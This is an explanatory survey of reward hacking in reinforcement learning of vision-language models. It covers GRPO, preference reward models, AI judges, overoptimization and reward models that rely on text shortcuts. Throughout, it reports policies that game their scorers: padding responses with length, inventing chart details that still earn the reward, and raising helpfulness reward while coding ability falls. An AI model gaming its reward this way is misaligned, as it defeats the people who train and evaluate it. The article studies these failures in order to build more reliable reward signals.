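# Reward hacking and the search for reliable reward signals in reinforcement learning of multimodal models

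## What is a reward signal, and when is it hacked?

In reinforcement learning, a model produces a response, a scorer assigns it a number called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, because they treat it as a rule that turns a prompt into probabilities over possible responses. Developers now use reinforcement learning to fine-tune multimodal models, which take in or produce images, video or audio as well as text. Much of the research concerns vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words.

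The reward is a proxy for the true objective, which is what the trainers want but can rarely compute. For example, they may want a model that reads charts correctly but have only a program that compares the end of each response with an answer key. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the reward without serving the true objective, or while harming it. The problem is older than language models. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a boat in a racing game that circled to collect power-ups instead of following the course.

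### One training step

Most systems that train on automatically checked answers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), according to *Reinforcement Learning in Vision* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025). *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO for math problems in text, and the algorithm needs little change to work with images.

A step begins with a prompt, say a chart and a question about it. The policy samples a group of G different responses to that one prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question; *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a well-known reasoning model, used 16. A scorer then gives each response a reward. In Wang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *VL-Rethinker*, a typical vision-language case, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. GRPO converts each reward rᵢ into an advantage, which measures how much better that response did than the rest of its group:

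Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

Suppose four responses earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. (Computing the standard deviation with G − 1 instead of G would give advantages of about ±0.87, with the same signs.) The update raises the probability of the responses with positive advantages and lowers that of the others. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move probabilities very far in one update, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference model, usually the starting one. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give identical probabilities and grows as the probabilities become more different.

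If all four responses earn the same reward, every numerator is zero, and so is the standard deviation. Some versions, such as the one in *Too Correct to Learn* (2026), therefore add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. All the advantages are zero, so the prompt contributes no learning signal. When Wang and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter model, the share of examples with non-zero advantages fell from about 40% to below 20% within 256 gradient steps, as the policy came to answer more questions either always correctly or always incorrectly.

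The formula also gives rare successes a strong push, which matters more for hacking. If only one response in a group of 16 earns a 1, its advantage is √15, or about 3.9, while each of the 15 failures gets about −0.26. This is desirable when the success is real, but if all 16 responses are bad and the scorer wrongly gives one of them a 1, that error produces the whole update. GRPO also gives every token (word or word fragment) in a response the same advantage, so the sentences leading up to a correct answer get as much credit as the answer itself, even if they are false.

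### Where the reward comes from

Human preferences are the oldest of the three main sources. An annotator sees two responses to one prompt and marks the better one, which yields a preference pair. Labelling every response during training would be far too slow and costly, so developers train a reward model on a stock of such pairs and let it do the scoring. The standard training loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons:

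L = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here x is the prompt with its image, y⁺ the preferred response, y⁻ the rejected one and r the reward model's score. The function σ turns the gap between the two scores into a predicted probability that the annotator prefers y⁺, and the loss is highest when the prediction is confident and wrong. Equal scores give a probability of one half and a loss of 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if y⁺ scores 2 points higher than y⁻ and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Only the gap enters the formula, so a score has meaning only in comparison with other scores. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) used this loss with an image among the inputs. The loss doesn't force the score to depend on the image, though. If the wording of the responses is enough to predict which one annotators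 preferred, the reward model can lower the loss without using the image.

An AI judge is a general model that developers prompt to score or compare responses. Using one removes most of the human labelling but introduces the judge's own errors. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that the policy then trains towards one model's approximation of human values, including its blind spots and linguistic biases.

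Verifiable rewards come from checking a response against a known answer or a fixed rule. Wu and colleagues list exact-match answers in mathematics, tests for code, and thresholds for the overlap between the region a model outlines in an image and the correct region. The program or model that runs the check is called the verifier.

*DeepSeek-R1* shows why many developers moved in this direction. Its developers used rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic instead of learned reward models, because they had seen such models hacked in large-scale training. They had no rule to check general helpfulness, so they used a reward model for it, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of the final training stage. The paper also reports an example of this hacking, a run in which the reward from the helpfulness model kept rising while performance on Codeforces, a set of programming-contest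 problems, fell.

Verifiable rewards are still proxies. A checker that evaluates only the final answer gives the same score to a sound derivation and a lucky guess.

### What counts as hacking

Skalse and colleagues gave the first formal definition. Write J(π) for the reward that a policy π earns on average. A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if there are two policies π and π′ for which

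J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

In words, moving from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Their example is a robot cleaning a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because the robot gets 1 for cleaning the attic alone and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have the two. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is not hackable, at least if the robot can only clean a room fully or not at all, because no choice of rooms gets a higher proxy reward than another while being worth less to the owner.

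Safe cases of this kind are rare. If the policy set includes every policy that chooses at random among actions, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this standard is demanding. A proxy fails it if the two rewards rank any two policies in opposite order, but real training reaches only a few policies, so a hackable reward may never be hacked.

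Later papers define hacking differently. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) counts a policy as hacking only if its true reward falls below that of the policy it started from. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) includes models that exploit a flawed check for higher reward without getting any better at the task. Suppose the reward rises throughout a run while true accuracy goes from 50% to 70% and then falls to 60%. The second half is hacking by the criterion of Skalse and colleagues but not by that of *Correlated Proxies*, since 60% is still above the starting point. If accuracy had stayed at 50% while the policy learned to exploit the scorer, only the 2026 paper's broader usage would apply. Hacking rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare without knowing which definition each paper used. The broader usage suits multimodal training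 best, because a reward that rises while the model gets no better at using images is already a failure.

### Why optimization finds a scorer's errors

Wahi (2026) explains in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that any procedure that keeps high-scoring outputs will also keep those that scored high by mistake. A policy can therefore exploit a scorer's weaknesses without representing them. The simplest such procedure is best-of-N, which samples N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. If one response in a hundred wrongly receives the top score, the chance of drawing at least one rises from 1% with a single sample to 63% with 100 samples. When such a response is drawn, best-of-N is likely to return it. Reinforcement learning goes further by making such responses more common in the next round of sampling.

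Some scoring errors are harmless. Wahi points out that a scorer that overrates every response by the same amount still ranks them correctly. Errors do harm when they rank a worse response above a better one, among responses the policy can produce.

The classic measurements are by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels for such a study would have cost too much, so they let a large "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of text responses. On these labels they trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimized policies against the proxies while tracking the gold score. The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the proxy score went on rising. They called this overoptimization. With d for the square root of the KL divergence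 from the starting policy, two curves fitted the gold score:

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the early gain and β the rate at which it decays. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and falls back to its starting value at twice that distance. Larger proxies and more preference data gave better gold scores. A larger policy gained less from the optimization but did not overoptimize more. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-N curve on up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results at 60,000. However, the gold score, which stood in for the truth, itself came from a model, and all the data were text.

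Their analysis also shows that independent, well-behaved noise in the proxy can't explain a falling true score. If the proxy were the true score plus such noise, optimization would partly select for noise, but the true score would keep rising. If the noise and the true score had equal variances, half of each gain in the proxy would be real. A fall in the true score must come from a different kind of error, for instance a type of response that the reward model consistently overrates.

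How far a proxy reward can safely be optimized depends on the data used to build it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of preference comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization adds no gain and may make the result worse. Because the dependence on M is logarithmic, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by a factor of only about 1.4.

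Rewards from exact checks can also be hacked, because a verifier can accept wrong responses. Suppose it accepts 60 responses in 100, of which 50 are correct, and after more training accepts 80, of which 45 are correct. The average reward has risen from 0.60 to 0.80, while correctness has fallen from 50% to 45%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out when training raises reward but lowers correctness. It also proves that it is impossible to tell from the record of prompts, responses and verifier labels alone whether any accepted response is wrong, because the record would look the same either way. Finding out requires an independent check of accepted responses.

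### What images add

In a text-only mathematics problem, the scorer can have access to everything the policy was given. When a problem includes an image, the evidence is in the pixels, but most scorers that need little compute take only the response text as input. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this limitation to the need for automated rewards that use little compute at scale. Such rewards tend to check for keywords, format or a matching answer string, and visual evidence is hard to verify in any of these ways.

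Suppose a bar chart shows a toy shop's sales by quarter, with the tallest bar, at about 60, in the fourth. The question asks which quarter had the highest sales. The policy responds that the red line climbs steadily to a peak of 85 in the fourth quarter, and concludes with "Q4". The chart has no red line and no value of 85, but the answer matches the key, so the reward is 1. If other responses in the group got the answer wrong, this one has a positive advantage. Every token shares that advantage, so the update makes the false description more likely along with the correct answer.

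The description is plausible, so nobody could catch this from the text alone. The policy may not have needed the chart either, because toy shops sell most before Christmas and even a blind guess is right one time in four. No harm has been done if the trainers only want correct answers to questions like this one. But if they want answers based on the image, the reward has reinforced the wrong behaviour, and the problem will appear on the first chart where the fourth quarter is not the highest.

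The gap between reward and accuracy can be large when the reward ignores content. When Yao and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on chart questions with a reward for format only, the reward grew 4.7-fold while accuracy grew 1.1-fold.

Giving a reward model the image helps only to the extent that the model can interpret it. In early experiments, Sun and colleagues used a reward model that took the image as input, but it sometimes failed to detect when the policy described things that were not there. They had built it from the same fine-tuned model as the policy, and it shared that model's weak connection between image and text. To address this, they also gave the reward model written captions of the image. The captions put part of the visual evidence into text that the reward model can compare with the response, but details they omit remain as hard to check as before.

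## What does human preference data cost, and what do reward models learn from it?

To produce multimodal preference data, people look at an image, read several responses about it and decide which is best. For *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) grouped 10 million examples by visual similarity and sampled about 30,000 questions, some of them about videos, on subjects from charts and mathematics to everyday scenes. Large models such as GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-72B wrote the responses. More than 50 annotators then spent two months labelling them, while 8 experts checked the results.

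The annotators scored each response for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethical problems such as privacy violations. They noted their reasons and then ranked the responses. One ranking yields several preference pairs (four responses without ties give six), so the 30,000 questions produced about 120,000 pairs. The annotators wrote a correct response if all the existing ones were equally poor, and made a worse one by inserting errors if all were equally good.

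The 9,575 questions that called for long responses make up about a third of the data. Each took over eight minutes on average according to the paper's main text, or six according to its appendix. At eight minutes each, they took almost 1,300 hours of work.

Simpler comparisons are much cheaper. Sun and colleagues paid $3,000, or 30 cents a pair, for the 10,000 pairs used to train their 2023 model, LLaVA-RLHF. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), online participants earned $12 an hour to compare chatbot responses. Comparing two written responses took 79 seconds on average, or 26 cents in wages. Comparing two spoken responses took 136 seconds, or 45 cents. Eight minutes at the same wage would cost $1.60.

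Human-labelled datasets of responses about images have mostly stayed small. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used only 1,400 examples, in which annotators corrected responses instead of ranking them. The datasets for training image generators are much larger, according to a list in *Multimodal Large Language Model is a Human-Aligned Annotator for Text-to-Image Generation* (Wu, Huang and Wei, 2024). This is probably because people can choose between two pictures at a glance but have to check a long description claim by claim.

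| Dataset | What the labels compare | Who labelled | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-RLHF | responses about images | crowdworkers | 10,000 pairs |
| RLHF-V | original and corrected responses about images | human annotators | 1,400 pairs |
| MM-RLHF | responses about images and videos | over 50 annotators, 8 experts | about 120,000 pairs |
| HPD v2 | generated images | human experts | 798,000 choices |
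| Pick-a-Pic v2 | generated images | web users | 851,000 choices |
| VisionPrefer | generated images | GPT-4 Vision | 1.2 million choices |

To save money, developers also built datasets in which AI models label responses about images. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) lists VLFeedback and RLAIF-V as examples. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trains a reward model without any human preference labels.

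### Why people can't score responses during training

The work multiplies if people have to score the policy's responses while it trains. At eight minutes a prompt, a small run with 649 prompts and five passes through the data would take 649 × 5 × 8 = 25,960 minutes of scoring, or about 433 hours. That is almost 11 weeks of full-time work for one person. Fifty annotators could finish in about nine hours each, but the policy would have to wait for their scores before every update.

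Even this estimate is low for GRPO, which often uses 16 or more responses per question, while Zhang and colleagues' annotators ranked about four. At the same pace per response, ranking groups of 16 would take over 1,700 hours. Yao and colleagues call real-time human evaluation at training scale "prohibitively expensive".

Developers therefore collect the labels in advance and train a reward model on them, but the labels become outdated as the policy changes. The annotators for LLaVA-RLHF compared responses that the model produced before reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the policy's responses become less and less like the ones the annotators compared. The preference data contained no such responses, so the reward model's training never corrected its mistakes on them, and the policy may learn to exploit those mistakes.

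One remedy is to collect new preferences on the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model. Sun and colleagues decided against this because of the cost. They also doubted that more pairs would make a reward model much better at judging multimodal responses. Another round on the scale of LLaVA-RLHF would cost only about $3,000, but one on the scale of MM-RLHF would take two more months.

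### How far annotators agree

Annotators often disagree. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports agreement rates of 63–73% for three well-known text preference datasets, compared with 50% by chance. The paper attributes most of the disagreement to real differences in what people prefer.

Disagreement between annotators limits how accurately a reward model can predict their labels. Suppose each annotator independently picks the majority's favourite with probability p. Two annotators then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement rate of 63% implies a p of about 0.75, and 73% implies about 0.84. Even a reward model that always picked the majority's favourite would match a single annotator's label only about 75–84% of the time.

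More raters make the labels more reliable, at a price. Broukhim and colleagues had 94 people rate pairs of responses to 100 prompts on a scale from 1 to 100. Some read the responses and others heard the same words. The measure of reliability was the intraclass correlation (ICC), roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the responses and not from the raters or chance. For a single reader it was only 0.24. For the average of k raters it rises to

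ICC(k) = k · ICC / (1 + (k − 1) · ICC)

which gives 0.49 for three readers and 0.74 for nine. Nine readers at 79 seconds each cost about $2.40 in wages for one comparison.

The same study found that preferences depend on the medium. Readers and listeners favoured the same response for only 53 of the 100 prompts, which is close to chance. Developers often convert text preference data into speech to train audio models, but this result suggests the labels may not hold after the conversion.

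When annotators judge images, how much they agree varies with the task. In *Aligned Machine* (2026), people compared texts and images for similarity of meaning. All the annotators agreed on 28.8% of the comparisons, and only a majority agreed on another 46.9%. Agreement was higher in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026), where people chose which of two images matched a description. Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, averaged 0.68 and ranged from 0.41 to 0.87 between pairs of annotators. One of the two images was correct by design, so the task was closer to checking a fact than expressing a preference.

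People also get facts wrong. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) gives an example from VL-RewardBench, a set of labelled response pairs for testing reward models. The question is how many tracks are visible in the snow. The photo clearly shows several, but the human-preferred response mentions only one.

A reward model can represent disagreement among annotators, but GRPO may discard it. If 65% of annotators prefer response A to response B, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when A scores log(0.65/0.35), or about 0.6 points, above B. If half the responses in a GRPO group are like A and half are like B, their advantages are +1 and −1 whether the gap is 0.6 points or 6, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. The policy therefore moves towards A as strongly as if every annotator had preferred it.

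Yu and colleagues also noted that annotators can't agree on an overall ranking of long responses about images, because each response usually has its own strengths and errors. The researchers instead asked annotators to correct the false passages, so that the original and corrected responses in each pair differ only where the original was wrong. The average response had 64 words and needed 2.65 corrections.

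They trained a model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy to favour the preferred responses without a separate reward model. On 146 test prompts, the share of responses with errors about objects fell from 33.6% to 21.9%, according to human annotators. The model hallucinated about as often after training on 200 corrections as it did after training on some 2,000 ranked pairs from LLaVA-RLHF.

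### How LLaVA-RLHF learned to write longer answers

To prevent hallucinations, or claims that the image doesn't support, Sun and colleagues told annotators to choose the response with fewer of them and to consider helpfulness only to break ties. The policy still learned to hack the original reward model by writing longer responses, which tended to contain more hallucinations.

Before reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter version of the policy scored 86.3 on LLaVA-Bench, a test of conversation about images, and 1.8 on MMHal-Bench, where a higher score means fewer hallucinations. Training with a reward model of the same size raised the LLaVA-Bench score to 87.8, and a 13-billion-parameter reward model raised it to 93.4. The MMHal-Bench score stayed at 1.8 with both reward models.

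The remedy gave the reward model five captions per image or, for some questions, three written explanations of the correct answer. The reward model had these texts both during training and when it scored the policy. The policy also lost reward for long responses and, on questions with a known answer, for choosing the wrong option. With these changes, the scores rose to 94.1 and 2.1.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the captions and how much from the penalties. GPT-4 graded both tests without seeing the images. Sun and colleagues warn that short or evasive responses can do well on MMHal-Bench, so a length penalty might raise the score without making the model better at interpreting images.

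### Reward models that barely need the image

*The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) measured how much reward models depend on patterns in text, including length. It used three preference sets. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V labelled the responses. POVID pairs a good response with a copy that has false details added. RLHF-V, the only one with human labels, pairs responses with their corrected versions.

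Li and colleagues turned the vision-language model InternVL2-8B into a reward model by replacing the layer that outputs words with one that outputs a score. They trained a separate copy on each set and tested every copy on held-out pairs from all three sets. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the preferred response got the higher score. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on VLFeedback | Tested on POVID | Tested on RLHF-V |
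|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

Average accuracy was 91.4% when the test pairs came from the same set as the training pairs, and 68.1% when they came from another set. The amount of training data explains little of this gap. Cutting VLFeedback from 79,000 training prompts to 3,000 lowered the resulting model's accuracy on the other two sets only from 79.3% to 78.8%. Human labels didn't guarantee better generalization. The model trained on RLHF-V, which has human labels, averaged 71.3% on the other sets, possibly because the two responses in an RLHF-V pair are versions of the same text, so a model can learn to recognize signs of editing.

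The reward model that Zhang and colleagues trained on MM-RLHF also did much worse outside its own data. It matched the annotators' preferences on 85% of 170 test pairs from MM-RLHF but scored only about 50% on VL-RewardBench. VL-RewardBench is the harder test, but GPT-4o's score fell only from 74% to 62% between the two. Other reward models with 7 billion parameters have since done better on VL-RewardBench, including two listed in *Learning What Matters* (2026) at 66% and 73%.

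Li and colleagues then removed the images. Reward models trained with images lost only 2.8 points of accuracy on familiar data when tested without images. Models trained and tested without images were just 1.2 points less accurate than the originals. On RLHF-V, for example, a text-only model reached 85.5%, compared with 87.0% for the full model. These figures show that a model can usually identify the corrected response from the wording alone, although Yu and colleagues had argued that corrections keep superficial patterns out of preference data.

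This doesn't prove that the full models ignore the image. On familiar data, the text and the image may favour the same response, so a model that uses both could still choose that response with only one of them. A better test is to use data where the text patterns are misleading.

To find such cases, Li and colleagues used each text-only model to split the unfamiliar test pairs into those it got right and those it got wrong. They compared the full model's accuracy on the two groups and called the difference shortcut-failure degradation. Suppose the text-only model gets 600 of 1,000 pairs right. If the full model is right on 85% of those and 45% of the other 400, its overall accuracy is 69% and the degradation is 40 points. A model that relied mainly on the image should do about equally well on both groups.

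The measured degradation averaged 39.5 points and ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 across the six combinations of training and test set. Some of it may come from very difficult or mislabelled pairs, which both models would get wrong. But the full models' scores also correlated with those of the text-only models, which supports the explanation that both had learned the same text patterns.

### Where the shortcuts come from

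POVID shows how the way a dataset is built can create a shortcut. Suppose the question is what colour a bus is, and the good response is "The bus is red". The bad response might be "The bus is red, and a man with an umbrella is waiting beside it", when there is no man in the image. Since the added details often have nothing to do with the question, a reward model can learn to treat unrequested detail as a sign of a bad response and rank the pair correctly without checking the image for a man.

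The rule fails when the extra detail is true and the shorter response is wrong. Li and colleagues slightly altered the two responses in a POVID example, and the full and text-only models then both preferred the worse one. MM-RLHF's annotators also inserted errors when all the responses to a question were good, so some of its pairs may contain a similar clue.

The sets also differ in how often the preferred response is the longer one, from 31.5% of pairs in POVID to 59.8% in VLFeedback and 67.8% in RLHF-V. A model that learned from POVID to favour short responses would usually be wrong on RLHF-V, which may help explain why accuracy there was below chance, at 47.8%. But length isn't the only clue, because the text-only models' accuracy on familiar data fell only slightly when Li and colleagues balanced the test sets for length.

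Training also favours patterns that are easy to learn, and text patterns are usually easier than visual ones because images contain more fine detail. One result fits this explanation: dividing images into more pieces preserves more detail, and it somewhat improved accuracy on unfamiliar data. But going from 6 pieces to 12 barely reduced the shortcut-failure degradation.

Li and colleagues consider it impractical to remove every shortcut from the data, since people may not notice many of them. They change the weight of each pair in training instead. A text-only model trains alongside the full model, and each pair gets the weight

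w = L_text / (L_text + L_full)

where L_text and L_full are the two models' losses on that pair. Suppose the full model is undecided, with a loss of 0.69. If the text-only model ranks the pair correctly by 2 points, its loss is 0.13 and the weight is about 0.15. If it ranks the pair wrongly by 2 points, its loss is 2.13 and the weight is about 0.75. The full model thus learns most from pairs that the text alone can't settle. Mislabelled pairs tend to give both models a high loss, so their weight stays near 0.5. After training, developers discard the text-only model, so scoring costs no more than before.

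With this change, the 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on unfamiliar data rose 10.4 points, from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar data fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. The 4-billion- and 2-billion-parameter versions gained only 6.8 and 6.4 points on unfamiliar data.

Li and colleagues also used the reward models for best-of-N with 64 responses to each question, and GPT-4o graded the selected responses. On MM-Vet, a broad test of vision-language skills, InternVL2-8B scored 43.4 without selection. Selection by the standard reward model trained on RLHF-V lowered the score to 39.9, while the reweighted version raised it to 44.5. The POVID model showed the same pattern on LLaVA-Bench, with scores of 73.3 without selection, 69.6 with the standard version and 73.8 with the reweighted one. The VLFeedback model improved the scores on all three tests even without reweighting, and reweighting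 improved them further. These experiments only selected among finished responses, so they don't show how reliable the reweighted models would be when a policy trains against them.

### What people still do better

Zhang and colleagues argue that people are better than models at noticing when none of the responses to a question is good. In one example, a geometry problem doesn't give enough information to calculate the length of a side. GPT-4o ranked a wrong response first, but the human annotators noticed that the problem couldn't be solved. In other examples, the answer options conflict with the question, or the image doesn't contain the detail the question asks about. In such cases, the annotators could reject all the responses and write a correct one.

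They also argue that people are better at finding small errors in long responses, but their measurements barely support this. GPT-4o agreed with the annotators on 95% of pairs for long-response questions, 69% for multiple-choice questions and 56% for short-response questions. The test used only about ten questions of each type, and the figures may not hold for current models because GPT-4o dates from 2024.

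Reward models also learned from the notes annotators wrote to explain their rankings. A reward model trained only to score responses reached 75% accuracy on the MM-RLHF test pairs. One that also learned to write a critique before scoring, using the annotators' notes as examples, reached 79%. Training on fuller critiques, which GPT-4o had expanded from the notes, raised accuracy to 85%. Accuracy reached 93% when the model was given the annotators' notes on the responses it was scoring, but this result is partly circular because those notes explain the ranking the model must predict.

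Zhang and colleagues found that human-labelled pairs improved a 7-billion-parameter policy far more than pairs chosen by reward models. However, the comparison is biased towards the human labels, because those pairs contained responses from stronger models, while the reward-model pairs were drawn only from the policy's own responses.

Developers can also reserve human labelling for the pairs that need it. Broukhim and colleagues found that ratings from AI models help predict how much people will agree about a response, so developers can use these ratings to choose those pairs cheaply.

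## How reliable are AI judges of images, video and text?

An AI judge is a model prompted to do an annotator's work. The prompt contains the question, the image and one or two responses. The judge scores a single response, often from 1 to 10, or picks the better of two. Developers may add a reference answer or a rubric, and many ask the judge to write out its reasoning before the verdict.

Comparing every pair of responses takes much more computation than scoring each response separately. For a GRPO group of 16 responses, scoring takes 16 judgments, while comparing every pair takes 120, or 240 if the judge evaluates each pair in both orders. If the judge writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning per judgment, one training prompt requires 16,000 tokens with scores and 240,000 with comparisons in both orders. A model performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so a judge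 with 32 billion parameters needs about 64 trillion operations to write 1,000 tokens, in addition to those needed to read the image and the responses. Best-of-N needs fewer comparisons because it only has to find the best response, and a knockout tournament among 16 responses does this in 15 comparisons.

Giving each response a single score takes little computation, but the scores are coarse. If the judge gives all 16 responses an 8, GRPO gets no training signal from that prompt. A trained reward model is less prone to such ties because its scores aren't limited to whole numbers, and it can score responses without writing out its reasoning. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) describes a reward model with 4 billion parameters that scores N responses together in one pass, which cuts computation by up to a factor of N.

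Researchers measure a judge's accuracy on human-labelled pairs, as they do for reward models. The order of the responses can distort the result, because many judges favour one position. *MJ1* (Kumar, Feng and Tang, 2026) reports that a judge in training chose response A about twice as often as response B, although the labels were balanced. Benchmarks therefore shuffle the responses or show each pair in both orders. When both orders are shown, a judge that always picks the first response scores exactly 50%.

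### The first benchmarks

*VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested 16 models on 1,250 pairs of responses about images. GPT-4o picked the better response in 65.4% of the pairs. Qwen2-VL-72B, a large open model, did so in 39.5%, which is worse than guessing.

The low scores partly reflect how Li and colleagues chose the pairs. They gave a large pool of existing pairs to four small vision-language models and kept the 3,785 that all four got wrong. People then discarded those with incorrect or ambiguous labels, which left 932. One of the four small models was Qwen2-VL-7B, so any weakness it shares with the larger model in its family pushes that model's score below 50%. The benchmark is good for comparing judges, but its error rates don't apply to ordinary pairs.

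The judges were wrong more often about perception than about reasoning. Their error rate was above 67% when the responses differed over whether an object was present or what it was, and 41.8% on reasoning tasks. Selection also accounts for some of this gap, because the 318 reasoning pairs came from a separate process that didn't require the small models to have misjudged them.

*Multimodal RewardBench* followed in early 2025 with 5,211 pairs in six domains. The best judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached 72% accuracy, and most models did poorly on reasoning and safety. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, was right on 86% of pairs about visual questions but only 65% of those about code, according to a table in *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025).

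Scores on both benchmarks have since risen. *You Only Judge Once* lists Gemini 2.5 Pro at 82.4% on Multimodal RewardBench and 70.5% on VL-RewardBench. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 72% on the first and 62.5% on the second, where both models' scores are averages that weight each category equally. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* points out that the public release of Multimodal RewardBench omits 500 pairs about toxicity, on which the early judges did badly. Without those pairs, Gemini 1.5 Pro would have scored about 73.5%, so most of the improvement on that benchmark is real.

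High scores from specially trained models call for more caution because their training data can overlap with the test. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* found that 326 of the VL-RewardBench pairs also appear in RLAIF-V, a common training set. Models trained on RLAIF-V got 80% of these pairs right, compared with 60–64% for models that had never seen them, but had no lead on the other 921 pairs. Jin and colleagues' reward model reached 76.3% on VL-RewardBench, but its training data included 83,000 pairs from RLAIF-V. It scored 94% on hallucination, the category that draws on RLAIF-V, and 60% on reasoning.

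### Multimodal RewardBench 2 and the present state

The early benchmarks cover only text responses. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026) added responses that contain images. Its four tasks are generating an image, editing one, producing a sequence of text and images such as an illustrated guide, and solving visual problems, sometimes with sketches. Each task has 1,000 pairs of responses from 23 models and agents.

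For the first three tasks, nine AI judges assessed every candidate pair in both orders, and Hu and colleagues dropped the pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. Three professional annotators, paid $85 an hour, then compared the two responses in each remaining pair. The researchers also removed pairs on which the annotators disagreed strongly or had no clear preference. About half of the 5,900 pairs remained. In the reasoning task, the preferred response had the right answer, and none of the three annotators found a major error in its reasoning. The other response had a wrong answer, or a right answer with faulty reasoning.

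The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

| Judge | Image generation | Image editing | Text and images | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 51.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 | 64.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 71.3 | 75.1 | 66.6 | 70.9 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 76.3 |
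| MJ1 | 80.2 | 78.1 | 73.5 | 76.4 | 77.0 |

The annotators agreed with one another on 95.6% of the pairs in the first three tasks. People look far more reliable than any AI judge here partly because the filters removed pairs that were easy for AI judges and pairs that were hard for people.

The last row is from March 2026. Kumar and colleagues started from an open model that scored 58.5%. It has 30 billion parameters and uses 3 billion of them for each token. Their judge describes the images, lists the claims in each response and checks those claims against its descriptions before scoring the responses. Without training, this procedure raised accuracy by 3.8 points on image editing and 1.7 points on reasoning. They then trained the model with GRPO, rewarding it for correct verdicts and for verdicts that stayed the same when the two responses swapped places.

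The result is impressive for such a small model, but it doesn't show that the model is the best judge. A difference of 0.7 points on 4,000 pairs is within sampling error, and Gemini 3 Pro did better on two of the four tasks. Kumar and colleagues also chose training data to match the benchmark's categories. Gemini 3 Pro dates from November 2025, so newer general models may score higher than both.

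The strongest argument for AI judges is that they can handle tasks without an answer key. No program can check whether an edited photo keeps the mood of the original. General judges also improve with each generation of models. Gemini 3 Pro, released about a year and a half after GPT-4o, scored almost 17 points higher. General judges also outperform many specialized reward models. On reasoning pairs with text-only responses, UnifiedReward, a reward model trained on human preferences, scored 55.1%, compared with 69.9% for Qwen3-VL-32B and 83.8% for GPT-5. Hu and colleagues suggest that older reward models fail on responses from newer systems because they were trained on nothing similar.

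An imperfect judge can still help select better responses. When GPT-5 chose from eight GPT-4o responses to each visual reasoning problem, accuracy rose from 32% to 45%. Across all the tasks and models in this experiment, judges with higher benchmark scores also selected better responses, although selection is a less demanding test of a judge than training.

### Judging without the evidence

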